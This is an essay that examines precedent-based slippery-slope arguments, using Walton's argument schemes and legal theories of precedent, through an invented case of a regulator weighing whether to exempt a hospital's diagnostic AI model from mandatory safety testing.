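# Slippery-slope precedent arguments against exempting one case from an AI safety rule

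## What the argument says and when it comes up

People use a precedent slippery-slope argument to oppose a request that may be harmless in itself. They claim that officials who excuse one case from a rule will then have to excuse similar cases, eventually leading to a result nobody should accept. In AI policy, the argument comes up when someone asks for an exemption from a safety rule and the people deciding see little wrong with the request except what it might lead to.

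Take an invented case. A regulator forbids the release of any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power until outside testers have checked whether it can help people carry out biological or cyber attacks. A hospital group has trained a diagnostic model above that threshold and asks to release it untested, because delay costs lives. One official wants to agree. Her colleague concedes that the model is probably harmless, but he fears this series:

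- A0: the hospital group's diagnostic model goes out untested.
- A1: other medical models go out untested.
- A2: so do models for scientific research.
- A3: so do general models, provided the developer sells them only to research customers.
- A4: general models go out untested to everyone.

The series has four links, each a claim that one exemption would lead to the next, and some are easier to believe than others. The step from A0 to A1 is short, since a second hospital can give the same reason for the same sort of product. The exemption at A2 is meant to help patients whom a new drug might save in ten years, rather than patients on a ward today, and it lets through models that know a good deal of laboratory biology, which is much of what the testers are looking for. At A3 the regulator considers only who buys a model, not what it is for, and at A4 it considers neither, so the rule is still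 on the books but protects nobody. The colleague needs all four links to hold, so his chain can be no more probable than its least probable link.

People argued this way long before AI existed. In *The Application of Logic* (1910), Alfred Sidgwick called it the objection to the thin end of the wedge, which holds that we must not do something because we should then be "logically bound to do something else which is plainly absurd or wrong". He found it in objections to Bills in Parliament, in disputes over what an existing Act means, and in a schoolmaster's refusal to let one boy off because he would then have to let off others when it would do more harm.

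Sidgwick also saw that the two sides usually disagree about the principle behind the request. The person who sees a wedge always sees a wider principle than the person proposing the change. The hospital group thinks it is asking the regulator to accept something like "a model that only diagnoses illness may skip a test for attack capabilities". The colleague hears "a model may skip the test when delay would cause deaths", and many developers could say that about their models. Sidgwick thought the two sides could settle this only by examining how the cases resemble each other, how they differ, and how much each resemblance and difference matters.

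The rule is invented, but similar proposals exist. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls for compulsory third-party testing of models above a compute threshold and for a government power to block release. The tests would cover four risks, including biological weapons and cybersecurity. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside his essay sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training and covers only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Most hospital groups would fall below both figures and would not need an exemption, but the invented rule has no such floor. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants Congress to require independent assessment and evaluation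 gates before deployment. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators have a draft that would give the government that power.

### Rules and the ways out of them

In *Unrules*, the legal scholars Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) define a rule as any statement that imposes a legal obligation, whether it requires or forbids something. A rule specifies whom it binds, what they must do and under what conditions. In AI, the word also has to cover commitments that companies make to themselves.

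An exemption is a decision not to apply a rule to a case the rule covers. A carve-out is an exemption for a whole class of cases, written into the rule. Coglianese and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their "carveouts" are made when the rule is written or amended and apply to everyone who meets the criteria, while their "dispensations" are granted later, to one applicant at a time. If the regulator grants the hospital group's request, it exempts a single applicant. If it amends the rule to read "medical models need no test", it creates a carve-out and goes from A0 to A1 in one step, without a second hospital applying.

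A precedent is an earlier decision that people treat as a reason, strong or weak, to decide a similar later case the same way. The colleague fears a cascade, which is a series of exemptions in which each makes the next more likely.

Exemptions are not unusual, and a serious rule with no exceptions is rare. Coglianese and colleagues counted words in US federal law and found roughly one that lifts an obligation for every five or six that impose one. The count mostly picks up provisions that allow exemptions, because agencies seldom publish the exemptions themselves in the sources the researchers searched. It is therefore little guide to how often exemptions are granted.

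Who can grant an exemption depends on where the rule comes from, and AI safety rules come from three places.

Some AI safety rules are statutes. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) describes the laws on frontier AI that California, New York and Illinois have passed, which deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The legislature can put a carve-out into a statute when it passes or amends it. An agency can excuse applicants from a statute only if the statute gives it that power. The power can be very broad. Coglianese and colleagues cite the REAL ID Act of 2005, in which Congress let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any legal requirement that stood in the way of building border barriers quickly. The Secretary then waived more than two dozen laws, including those that would normally have required environmental reviews.

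Others are decisions by a regulator. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, the company shut both off for all customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). About two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported, the government relaxed the controls after working with the company. In a letter of June 30, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model. The department had repealed its own rule, whereas an exemption would have let, say, one foreign hospital keep its access while the ban stood for everyone else. Coglianese and colleagues found that American administrative law generally makes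 an agency go through more procedure to impose an obligation than to lift one.

The remaining rules are companies' own policies, and the company that wrote the policy also decides when to depart from it. Anthropic's framework would change that somewhat by legally requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, name the officer responsible for it, describe how they modify it, and certify each year that they have complied. A company that quietly exempted one of its own models would then be breaking the law as well as its own policy, though it could still rewrite the policy first.

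The hospital group's request concerns a regulator's rule, so the regulator decides, provided the statute behind it allows exemptions at all.

### Arguments that are easy to confuse with it

People use "slippery slope" for several different objections, and the hospital group would need a different answer to each.

The simplest objection to the regulator releasing the diagnostic model is that nobody has checked what it can do, and it may have learned enough biology to help someone make a pathogen. In *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (2015) calls this an argument from negative consequences: we should not do something because bad things will plausibly follow. He treats slippery-slope arguments as one type of argument from negative consequences, and he complains that students who have just learned the term apply it to any warning about consequences. The precedent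 argument adds a concession. David Mayo, in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*, builds on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who holds that a slippery-slope argument grants that the "instant case" is unobjectionable and places the problem in a later "danger case". Good evidence that the diagnostic model is harmless would defeat the simple objection but not the colleague's argument, because he has already granted that it is harmless.

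Mayo adds that there must be cases between the first step and the disaster. A warning that one step leads straight to disaster describes a cliff, not a slope. If the colleague said only "exempt this model and soon every model will go out untested", he would be leaving out the intermediate cases, which anyone could check.

A causal slope also has intermediate steps, but each one leads to the next by changing the circumstances. Suppose the outside testers depend on fees. Each exemption takes work away from them, some of them close, the queue for the rest gets longer, and the next applicant can truthfully say that delay has become worse. The regulator could grant many more exemptions this way without anyone mentioning the hospital group's. In a precedent slope, the second hospital points to the first and asks to be treated alike, and the regulator feels bound to agree or to explain why not.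 Walton describes precedent as pushing the decision-maker along by a logical route, not a causal one.

Logical and causal slopes are hard to tell apart in practice. Mayo imagines an employer who is thinking of improving one worker's conditions. The slope looks logical if he worries that fairness will then oblige him to do the same for all, and causal if he worries only that the other workers will come to expect it. But they would expect it because they think he is obliged. The second hospital is in the same position as those workers. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A carefully reasoned decision that explains what is special about the hospital group's model might hold off the second applicant, but it would not bring back any testers.

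A slippery slope can also start from a vague word. Suppose the regulator exempts "medical" models. A model that diagnoses illness is medical. One that suggests doses presumably is too, and perhaps one that searches for new drugs, but it is less clear whether the word covers a model that designs proteins or a general assistant that doctors happen to use. This is the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. The regulator doesn't need to grant a new exemption for this to happen, because the existing one covers more models as people read "medical" more broadly.

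Philosophers disagree about whether every slippery slope depends on vagueness. Walton holds that vagueness is essential, since it creates a grey zone in which nobody can say exactly where stopping becomes impossible, and he builds that zone into his general scheme for the argument. Stancu (2026), in *Where do slippery slopes live*, doubts that all slopes involve it. The hospital series gives Stancu some support. Vagueness helps with the first two links, where "medical" shades into "scientific". The last link involves little vagueness, because the line between a developer selling only to research customers and selling to everyone is fairly sharp, and a regulator under pressure could knowingly cross it.

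### Whether it is a fallacy

Many people first meet the slippery slope in a list of errors in reasoning. *Slippery Slope* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, quotes Patrick Hurley's logic textbook, which defines the fallacy as an argument whose conclusion depends on an alleged chain reaction that there is "not sufficient reason" to expect. Walton traces this classification back at least to Monroe Beardsley's 1966 textbook, which listed slippery slopes under informal fallacies, though by the 1975 edition Beardsley allowed that some of them are good arguments. Walton also searched Google's database of books for the phrase "slippery slope fallacy" and found no occurrences in 1960 and a peak in the 1990s.

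The textbooks are right that the argument can be faulty. Mayo thinks it gets onto their lists of fallacies mainly because people exaggerate the risk that the first case will lead to the last. People can also easily leave out the steps in between. When Britain allowed the creation of babies with genetic material from three people in 2015, opponents called it the first step towards designer babies. *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure does not automatically mean approving others. Walton calls the exchange a stalemate because the reply was fair and the opponents had not yet given the intermediate steps that might have answered it.

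But by Hurley's definition, a slippery-slope argument is a fallacy only when its chain lacks enough support, so Mayo can call legitimate slope arguments "commonplace". We use them on ourselves when deciding whether to eat the first potato chip. Lawyers have also used them seriously. Walton cites the US Supreme Court's 1989 decision protecting a man who had burned an American flag. Justice Brennan asked whether a government that could forbid this could also forbid burning state flags, or copies of the presidential seal or the Constitution. He argued that judges would end up choosing among symbols by their own political preferences.

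Walton's own model of a reasonable slope supports the colleague less than it first appears to. He admits that the literature offers hardly any clear example, so he invents one in which a father warns his daughter off heroin. The warning is sensible because heroin is addictive, but addiction would not drive a regulator to exempt a second hospital. Brennan's argument is closer to the hospital case because it concerns what a decision would commit the decision-makers to. However, a supreme court's rulings bind lower courts in a way that a regulator's favour to one applicant may not bind later decisions.

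In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) calls slopes "a real cause for concern" but limits that concern. Nearly every society creates a police force, even though doing so has led to a police state in some places. Yet he has little patience with the stock reply that we can always draw a sensible line later. We can, but the people in charge later may not, because they may have other views, less time, or pressure from a minister. The official who wants to help the hospital group could write an excellent decision explaining why A0 is special, and her successor could still reach A2.

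Refusing the exemption would also do harm. Volokh uses the term "slippery slope inefficiency" for the loss when people reject a good first step for fear of a bad later one, and here the loss would be patients' lives. Under Mayo's test, a slippery-slope argument is legitimate only if the first case significantly raises the risk of the last, and the last is bad enough for that risk to outweigh the first case's benefits. The colleague therefore has to show that releasing one diagnostic model makes A4 noticeably more likely than it already was. Showing how bad A4 would be is not enough, and the hospital group would probably grant that readily.

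## Writing out the argument and questioning each step

We need the colleague's premises on paper to judge whether he has shown that one exemption makes A4 more likely. From the 1980s until his death in 2020, Walton designed templates for writing out arguments, which he called argumentation schemes. A scheme sets out the premises and conclusion of a common type of argument and leaves blanks for the particulars. Each scheme comes with standard "critical questions", and the argument is weakened if the person making it cannot answer them. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making the commitments of AI agents auditable, describes a filled-in scheme as provisional support, not proof.

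*A User's Compendium of Schemes*, a chapter by Walton, Reed and Macagno (2012, first printed in 2008), collects the schemes into one numbered list. The precedent slippery slope is number 50 of 60, separate from slopes that depend on vague words. Researchers still use the list. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) describes a system that gives language models a catalogue of argument types, including the precedent slippery slope, to help them rebuild people's arguments as premises and conclusions. But the researchers also put "slippery slope" on the list of fallacies that they had a model plant in other arguments.

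### Two versions of the scheme

In his 1992 book on slippery slopes, Walton gave the precedent type three premises and a conclusion. For the hospital group they come out like this:

- The hospital group claims that its diagnostic model is an exception to the testing rule.
- The diagnostic model resembles other medical models, which resemble research models, and so on down to general models sold to everyone, so a ruling on the first case starts a chain of similar rulings.
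- The chain would end with a rule that protects nobody, which is intolerable.
- Therefore the regulator cannot treat the diagnostic model as an exception.

The premise about resemblance holds for neighbouring cases, but a diagnostic model and a general model on sale to everyone have little in common beyond the computing power used to build them. The exemptions keep spreading only if the regulator compares each applicant with the most recent exemption. If it compared every applicant with the hospital group, the resemblance would end early, probably at A2.

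By 2015 Walton thought his older schemes left out what makes a slope slippery. His basic scheme, meant to fit every slippery-slope argument, has six premises.

| Walton's premise | In the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Initial | The regulator is considering whether to let the diagnostic model out untested (A0). |
| Sequential | A0 would lead to A1, A1 to A2, A2 to A3 and A3 to A4. |
| Indeterminacy | The series contains a grey zone with no exact edges, probably where medical models shade into research models. |
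| Control | Until some point in the grey zone, the regulator can still refuse the next applicant. |
| Loss of control | Past that point, the regulator has to go on granting exemptions until it reaches A4. |
| Catastrophic outcome | At A4 general models go out untested to everyone, including any that could help with an attack. |

The conclusion is that the regulator should refuse A0.

Most of this is easy to fill in, but the loss of control is not. Walton built the scheme around his heroin example, but a regulator with the legal power to refuse its first applicant normally has the same power over its fortieth. Walton adds in a footnote that even the heroin slide is not inevitable, since medical help sometimes works. The colleague would do better to say that refusing gets harder with each exemption, but then he has to soften his conclusion too. In his textbook *Fundamentals of Critical Argumentation*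 (2006), Walton says that claiming the disaster *will* happen takes more support than claiming it *may*, and that we should be very sceptical of anyone who says it *must*.

The official might reply that she will grant A0 and then stop, well before the grey zone. Walton anticipated this reply. He says people who warn of a slippery slope usually mean that nobody can tell beforehand at which step control will be lost, rather than that it may be lost at the very first one, so a person can sincerely believe she can stop for some time after she no longer can.

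Walton calls a factor that makes refusing harder a "driver". He uses the Supreme Court's flag-burning case to identify four drivers for precedent. The first is a legal system in which earlier decisions can bind later ones. The second is commitment, because a person who accepts a reason in one case looks inconsistent if she rejects it in the next. The third is the open texture of legal terms, which people reinterpret as new cases come up. The fourth is the principle of treating similar cases alike.

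The regulator is not a court, and how far its exemptions bind it is a separate question with a large literature. The other drivers plainly could operate here. The official would find it awkward to reject "delay costs lives" from one hospital group after accepting it from another. Her word "medical" can be read more broadly, and the second hospital will certainly say that it deserves the same treatment. But Walton treats a driver as an extra premise supporting a particular part of the argument, so the colleague can't list four drivers and assume they support every step equally. Commitment and similarity most strongly support the step from A0 to A1, and open texture most strongly supports the step from A1 to A2. The colleague has not yet named a driver for the last step, from research customers to everyone.

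### Four kinds of precedent argument

Walton's 1992 book divides precedent slopes into four subtypes, building on distinctions by the philosopher Bernard Williams. The list comes from van der Burg's 1993 critical review, *Slippery Slope Arguments by Douglas Walton*, and the AI examples are invented.

- In a dangerous precedent argument, the first exemption leads by steps to something terrible: one diagnostic model skips the test, and eventually general models skip it too.
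- In an arbitrary results argument, the first exemption leaves no principled place for a new line: once a model that reads scans is exempt, any choice among models that suggest doses, plan trials or search for drugs looks random.
- In a feasibility argument, each exemption is acceptable but all of them together are not: the regulator can keep watch on five untested models after release, but not on five hundred.
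- In an added authority argument, the first exemption creates a power that someone will misuse: an official who may declare a hospital's model harmless without a test can later do the same for a company with friends in government.

The colleague is making the dangerous precedent argument. If he switched to the feasibility argument, he would need to find many good cases instead of a bad one further down the slope, and the useful evidence would be a count of likely applicants. The hospital group would also need a different answer. Showing that its model is special would not help much if five hundred developers have models that are each special in some way, but a limit on the number of exemptions might help.

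Van der Burg denies that added authority is a slippery slope. Walton's example was a warning, made before 1933, against letting Hitler gain power. Van der Burg compares this to advising a friend not to lend her car to a careless driver, since both involve a single decision that someone else then abuses. He suggests that in a real slope, the same person or institution takes a series of actions that are alike in relevant respects.

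The hospital series meets both conditions, since one regulator takes every step and every step is an exemption from one rule. Some added authority arguments also meet them. On his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh describes a court whose reasoning implies that courts may decide which ideas are wrong and therefore punishable. Later judges could rely on that authority to uphold the suppression of antiwar or socialist ideas. Courts rule on the same kind of question at each step, which makes this much closer to a series of exemptions than to the borrowed car example.

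### Which steps are stated, and which are missing

In the 2006 textbook, Walton gives three questions for any slippery slope argument: which steps between the first action and the disaster the arguer has given, which further steps the sequence needs, and where its weakest links are. His longer 2017 list, quoted in Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, keeps those questions in almost the same words. It also covers whether the disaster is supposed to follow necessarily and whether the arguer has shown that it would be catastrophic. The 2015 article includes the bright-line question, which is whether a clear boundary would stop the slide inside the grey zone.

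None of these questions mentions precedent. But the 1992 book treats the precedent type separately, and van der Burg reports that Walton identified critical questions there for each of his main types. The general questions are enough to find the doubtful links in the hospital case, but testing those links requires the questions for analogy and precedent.

The colleague has stated more of his argument than most people do, because he has named three exemptions between the first and the last, and anyone can ask about each. But somebody also has to apply for each exemption and give a reason, and an official has to accept it. He has described these steps only for A1, where another hospital can repeat what the first one said. Between A1 and A2 he probably needs a model that searches for new drugs, which is medical in one sense and scientific in another. Between A3 and A4 he needs to explain how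 "research customers" becomes everyone. Perhaps the regulator first allows sales to universities, then to company laboratories, then to any firm with a research department, and finally to anyone who ticks a box.

Adding steps makes each jump smaller and easier to believe, but the colleague then has more jumps to defend. The arithmetic for combining the probabilities comes later.

Many slippery-slope arguments give no intermediate steps. Walton calls these compressed. His examples include the claim that if we allow gay marriage, people will want to marry their pets, and the claim that if Britain accepts voluntary identity cards, it will end up with compulsory ones. He thinks the second is much easier to believe, yet both have the same bare form. A compressed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, but because its maker leaves out the steps, the other side has nothing to examine.

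For Walton, this determines who has to argue next. If the colleague had said only "exempt this hospital and the rule is finished", the official could fairly have answered as *The Economist* did about designer babies. She would not have to disprove a chain he had never described, and the burden of proof would stay with him until he filled enough gaps. She should also ask him to fill them himself. Walton warns that a critic who supplies the missing premises may be attacking a straw man, because the arguer may never have had them in mind.

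Once the colleague has given a plausible series of steps, the burden of proof shifts to her. She can't shift it back just by calling his argument a slippery slope, although Walton notes that the label often puts people on the defensive.

### The weakest link

Each link in the series depends on someone arguing that a new case is like an old one. Walton's textbook gives three questions for testing such an argument. Do the two cases differ in ways that weaken the comparison? Is the claim about the first case true? Is there another similar case that supports the opposite conclusion?

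An argument from precedent needs more than a likeness between two cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes following an earlier decision because the later case is the *same* from following it because the later case is *similar*, and asks why the earlier decision should affect the later one in either situation. Stevens (2016), in a doctoral thesis on precedent, analyses an argument by precedent as an analogy between the two cases joined to a rule that the judge must follow the earlier decision if they are legally the same. An applicant who cites the hospital group's exemption therefore needs to show a good likeness between the cases and give a reason why that likeness should affect this regulator's decision.

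The link from A0 to A1 holds up well under these questions. If another hospital has a model that reads the same scans, there may be no important difference between the two cases. The group's best objection is that A1 covers "other medical models", which is a wider class than "diagnostic models like this one". Volokh similarly argues on his blog that saying a decision will set a precedent is a weak argument against it, because its supporters can ask for it on narrower grounds.

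The comparison is weaker in the step from A1 to A2, since neither of the hospital group's reasons, that its model is probably harmless and that patients are dying now, applies to research models. The step is plausible mainly because "medical" is vague. A company with a drug-search model can truthfully call its work medical, and an official with a long queue may not check much further.

The applicant changes the subject from the model to the buyer between A2 and A3. If research laboratories may already use untested research models, he says, they should be trusted with a general one. The regulator can reasonably answer that a general model may also be able to write code for a cyber attack.

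The weakest step is from A3 to A4. At A3, the regulator allows the release of untested general models because only research customers can buy them. A developer who wants to sell to everyone doesn't meet that condition, and citing the A3 decision would draw attention to this. If anything, A3 is a precedent against A4. The colleague could strengthen the argument by describing how the definition of "research customer" might widen, or by giving up on precedent at this step and predicting that the regulator will yield to commercial pressure. He has not offered the evidence that either would need.

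This is an odd place for a slope to be weakest, since in Walton's picture the slide gets faster after the grey zone.

The colleague can still respond to the hospital group by shortening his chain. He can argue that A3, where powerful general models go untested to thousands of laboratories, is bad enough without A4. This removes his weakest link, but he then has to answer Walton's question about whether the outcome is really catastrophic. Hardly anyone would ask that about A4, but people could reasonably disagree about A3, because the buyers might be known and fairly careful. The link from A1 to A2 matters most in the shorter chain, since both reasons for the first exemption fail there.

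The two remaining questions about analogy also bear on the later links. One is whether the first exemption was right. If the diagnostic model turned out to help people make pathogens, the next applicant would not want to cite its exemption. The other is whether a similar case went the other way. In Walton's example, Ronald Reagan compared the Contra rebels in Nicaragua with the American patriots of the War of Independence, and an opponent in Congress then compared aiding them with going into Vietnam. A regulator creates its own counterexamples when it refuses exemptions. If it exempted the hospital group in March and turned down a protein-design model in April, a drug company applying in May would have to deal with both precedents.

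The regulator would need a bright line in the vague area around A1 and A2. It might exempt only models that take a patient's data and return a diagnosis. Walton allows a critic to argue that some line can be found even if she doesn't yet know what it is, since courts often sharpen a vague term by testing it on new cases. That is generous to the critic, because the colleague is worried about this particular regulator and shouldn't be much reassured by a promise that somebody will eventually find a line. The hospital group would do better to propose wording, though writing a boundary that holds is a separate problem.

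### Walton's six replies

Van der Burg lists six tactics that Walton gives for answering a slippery-slope argument, and the hospital group could try them all.

The group can deny that the bad consequences will follow. Walton advises attacking the weakest links, the earliest links, or both. If the group breaks the link to A4, it rules out the worst result but leaves the regulator worried about A2 and A3. Breaking the link from A1 to A2 is harder, but it deals with everything further down as well.

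The weakest of the hospital group's six possible replies is that nobody knows the future. Walton thinks it too harsh to dismiss slippery slopes as speculation, because every decision relies on predictions. The hospital group also relies on a prediction when it says that delay will lead to deaths.

The hospital can change its request so that the feared consequences no longer follow, perhaps by using the model only in its own wards. Or it can pursue the same aim another way, such as by asking the testers to examine its model first. These are good replies because they may end the dispute without anyone having to predict whether one exemption would lead to others, though other applicants could then ask to be tested first too.

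The group can also argue that the benefits outweigh the risk, or that refusing would turn out worse. For the second claim, it might predict that hospitals, once refused, will persuade the legislature to exempt all medical models. Like the colleague's prediction, this one involves a chain of events, so the group should explain the steps in between to him, just as he should to them.

### Objections to the scheme

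Van der Burg doubts that precedent and vagueness belong in separate categories. He observes that people who argue from precedent say we can no longer draw a line after the first exemption, and people who argue from vagueness explain why we can't. He sees the two as aspects of the same argument and complains that Walton never argues for separating them.

He seems to be right about A1 and A2. But suppose the regulator exempts one named model from one named hospital group, in a decision with no vague words. A second hospital can still ask why it should be treated differently. Precedent can therefore work without vagueness, and defining "medical" more tightly would not remove it. Stevens (2023), in *Precedent Slippery Slopes*, also argues for keeping a separate type. She holds that a special kind of slope argument operates where courts follow precedent, and that its mechanism explains why slippery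 slopes are so strong there. Her subject is the common law, so her argument helps the colleague only to the extent that his regulator behaves like a court.

Van der Burg's other complaint is more damaging. Walton treats a slope as a series of presumptions, each of which stands until somebody challenges it. Van der Burg thinks this hides what supports the argument, which must be either a relevant similarity between the cases or evidence that one event will probably follow another. He also suspects that this step-by-step structure explains why slippery slopes persuade people more than they should. Each step looks unobjectionable, so we feel obliged to accept it and don't ask how likely the whole series is.

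His example is euthanasia in the Netherlands, as it looked in 1993. He thought many American doctors, lawyers and ethicists saw a country that had tolerated one narrow practice and then dropped its conditions one after another, while most of their Dutch counterparts saw a long public discussion that began with the easier cases and moved on to harder ones. He sided with the Dutch, and suggested that the disagreement came partly from how far people trusted doctors and the rest of society. People could disagree in the same way about an AI regulator that had granted ten exemptions, with those who distrusted it seeing ten steps down a slope and those who trusted it seeing ten separate decisions.

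Walton can reply that he never meant the scheme to replace evidence. In 2015 he wrote that slippery-slope arguments need a great deal of support, often from the facts of the particular case. By filling in the scheme, the hospital group and the colleague have at least learned which facts to look for, such as whether regulators that exempt medical products go on to exempt research products. But Walton would then be conceding van der Burg's main point, because a colleague who has filled in every premise and looked up nothing has still given the regulator very little reason to refuse the exemption.

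Hinton wants a much narrower definition. He counts an argument as a slippery slope only if the first step commits a person to accepting the later ones, or at least leaves him unable to oppose them rationally. Otherwise, he considers it an ordinary prediction of bad consequences with more steps. He puts Walton's heroin example in that group because the addict never commits himself to the view that taking more is reasonable. Hinton also rejects the idea that control disappears partway down the slope. If logic drives the slope, the person loses control at the first step, and if he can still stop at the second, Hinton questions what force the warning has.

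His own scheme has three premises: accepting the first proposal would break a principle, we need that principle to argue against later proposals, and the last of those proposals is clearly undesirable. The colleague's argument is weak on the first two. The principle would be that no model above the threshold is released untested. Exempting the hospital group might break it, or might only let another principle outweigh it, as self-defence outweighs the rule against killing without abolishing it. Even without the principle, the regulator could oppose A4 on the grounds that general models may be dangerous and no patient is waiting for them. Hinton finds the same fault in the argument that same-sex marriage would lead to marriage with children, since the objections to child marriage never depended on the principle that marriage is between a man and a woman.

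Hinton treats precedent as a separate argument. A precedent commits us to doing the same in similar cases, which we can easily foresee, while a slippery slope is powerful partly because nobody knows how far down it goes. On this view, A0 might commit the regulator to A1, but the remaining links would need some other support.

That is a useful test of logic, and the colleague should accept that nothing in A0 rationally obliges the regulator to reach A4. But he fears that the regulator may get there without being obliged to. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), whom Hinton quotes in support of his definition, write in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that one practical argument *tends* to lead to another, which is much weaker than commitment. In *Living on a Slippery Slope*, the philosopher Hugh LaFollette adds that a logical slope may move people or institutions even when its logic is flawed. An official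 may exempt the drug-search model because of a bad analogy with the hospital group's model, and the drug-search model will be just as untested as if the analogy had been good. The colleague then has to show how often officials accept bad analogies, which is an empirical question, as Hinton would point out.

Hinton also says that most of Walton's critical questions are not critical. Asking which steps are missing gives you information about the argument, but you may accept the conclusion without a correct answer to that question. Hinton seems right about the wording. In the textbook, however, Walton tells readers to find the weakest links so that they can ask more specific questions about them, and in the hospital case, specific questions about differences between the cases revealed the problem at A4.

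Lumer (2022) raises the deepest objection in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*. He thinks Walton's whole method is neither effective nor properly justified. Walton collected arguments that people commonly use and tidied them into standard forms. Lumer thinks we should start instead from the purpose of argument, which is to give people justified beliefs. A valid argument should then guarantee that its conclusion is true, close to the truth or probably true. This normally requires true premises from which the conclusion follows deductively or probabilistically. Walton's schemes mostly leave out a premise needed for this, and much depends on whether an opponent happens to ask the right question. In an earlier paper, Lumer called many of the schemes fallacious by this standard.

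The best defence is that Walton offered presumptions which later evidence can overturn, and that a checklist is useful to an official deciding on an application even if it proves nothing. *TRACE* uses the schemes in roughly this way, basing part of an argument's score on the share of applicable critical questions that have been answered. Such a score could show the official that the colleague has skipped a question, but it would be a poor guide to whether his answers are good.

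But Lumer's standard does expose a gap in the hospital case. Even if the regulator accepts all six premises in the milder form, in which each exemption makes the next one likelier, it doesn't follow that it should refuse A0. Mayo's test requires a significant rise in risk that outweighs the first exemption's benefits, and none of the premises deals with that. Walton's textbook lists the missing questions under arguments from consequences in general: how probable the consequences are, what evidence supports the prediction, and whether there are consequences of the opposite kind to take into account. They apply here too, because he classes every slippery slope as an argument from consequences. A regulator who only filled in the table above would not have considered the patients who may die while the model's test is pending.

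## Does one exemption bind the next decision?

The colleague assumes that once the regulator has excused the hospital group, it will have to excuse others. Courts have had this kind of obligation for centuries, and legal philosophers have tried to define it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lawyers agree that a precedent applies when the later case is the same as the earlier one, but they disagree about what makes two cases the same. No two cases are identical, since they differ at least in when or where they happened. A court therefore always has to work out which general categories the facts fall under, according to the abstract in Leiter Reports' *Realism about Precedent* (2022).

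The encyclopedia illustrates this with the case of a person who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable, although the two had no contract. A later court could describe the bottle as a beverage, something people consume, an article for human use, or something that can injure people if its maker is careless. Each description covers more manufacturers than the one before. The hospital group's product could likewise be described as a scan reader, a diagnostic tool, a medical model, or a thing that saves lives.

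### Rules, analogies and rankings

On the simplest account, a precedent sets a rule. If the regulator's decision amounts to "a model may skip the test when delay would cause deaths", the regulator must apply that rule to every applicant who qualifies or openly overturn it. This account would support the colleague's argument, because many drug companies qualify.

Courts can, however, distinguish a precedent, which means declining to follow it because of a relevant difference between the cases. The encyclopedia gives two limits on this. The later court may add conditions to the earlier ruling but not remove any, and the narrower ruling must still produce the earlier result. The regulator could therefore add "and the model does not give laboratory instructions", because the hospital group's model doesn't. If the hospital group makes a profit, the regulator could not add "and the applicant is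 a charity", because that condition would have ruled out the first exemption.

A precedent can also support an analogy. An applicant not covered by any rule in the first decision can still argue that his case is close enough to deserve the same answer. More applicants can argue this way, but each has a weaker claim. For example, a developer of research models can cite the hospital group's exemption, and the regulator can reply that the resemblance is slight. In *Reasoning by Precedent*, Stevens (2018) fully reviews the objections to both accounts and concludes that each can survive with amendments.

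The philosopher John Horty, building on a proposal by Grant Lamond, has developed another account, in which a precedent records how the decision-maker ranked the reasons on one side against those on the other. Later decision-makers may decide as they like so long as they don't contradict that ranking. Horty proves that this account permits exactly the same decisions as the rule account does once courts can distinguish cases within the two limits above. His version makes it easier to see what a particular exemption has settled.

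### Ranking the reasons in the hospital case

Suppose the regulator has two reasons to exempt the hospital group:

- *Lives*: patients may die while the test is pending.
- *Closed*: the model returns only a diagnosis and cannot answer open-ended questions.

It also has two reasons to refuse:

- *Scale*: the model took more computing power than the threshold, so it may have abilities nobody intended.
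- *Biology*: the model has learned some biology.

The regulator grants the exemption, citing *lives* and *closed* together as the reason. It has therefore ranked that pair above *scale* and *biology*, whether those two occur together or separately. It has not said whether *lives* alone would have been enough.

A second hospital group then applies for an exemption. Its model also reads scans, its patients are also waiting, and the model was trained only on images, so *biology* doesn't count against it. To refuse, the regulator would have to rank *scale* above *lives* and *closed* together, but it ranked those two above *scale* when it exempted the first group. It must therefore exempt the second group, whose case is at least as strong.

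The next applicant is a drug company with an AI laboratory assistant. The company can cite *lives*, and *scale* and *biology* count against it as before. But its model also gives step-by-step laboratory instructions, a factor the regulator has not weighed before. The regulator can refuse for that reason without contradicting itself. If it does, it ranks laboratory instructions above *lives*, and that ranking will count against the next such company.

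The ground stated for the original exemption makes no difference to these two applicants, but it does to others. The table adds a chat assistant for emergency nurses and a model that designs proteins, and lists three grounds the regulator could choose for that exemption.

| Later applicant | Reasons for | Reasons against | Ground was *lives* | Ground was *closed* | Ground was both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
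| Second scan reader | *lives*, *closed* | *scale* | must exempt | must exempt | must exempt |
| Nurses' chat assistant | *lives* | *scale*, *biology* | must exempt | may refuse | may refuse |
| Protein designer | *closed* | *scale*, *biology* | may refuse | must exempt | may refuse |
| Laboratory assistant | *lives* | *scale*, *biology*, laboratory instructions | may refuse | may refuse | may refuse |

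The ground the regulator chooses for exempting the hospital group affects what the regulator owes to everyone else, but it doesn't change the group's exemption or when the group gets it.

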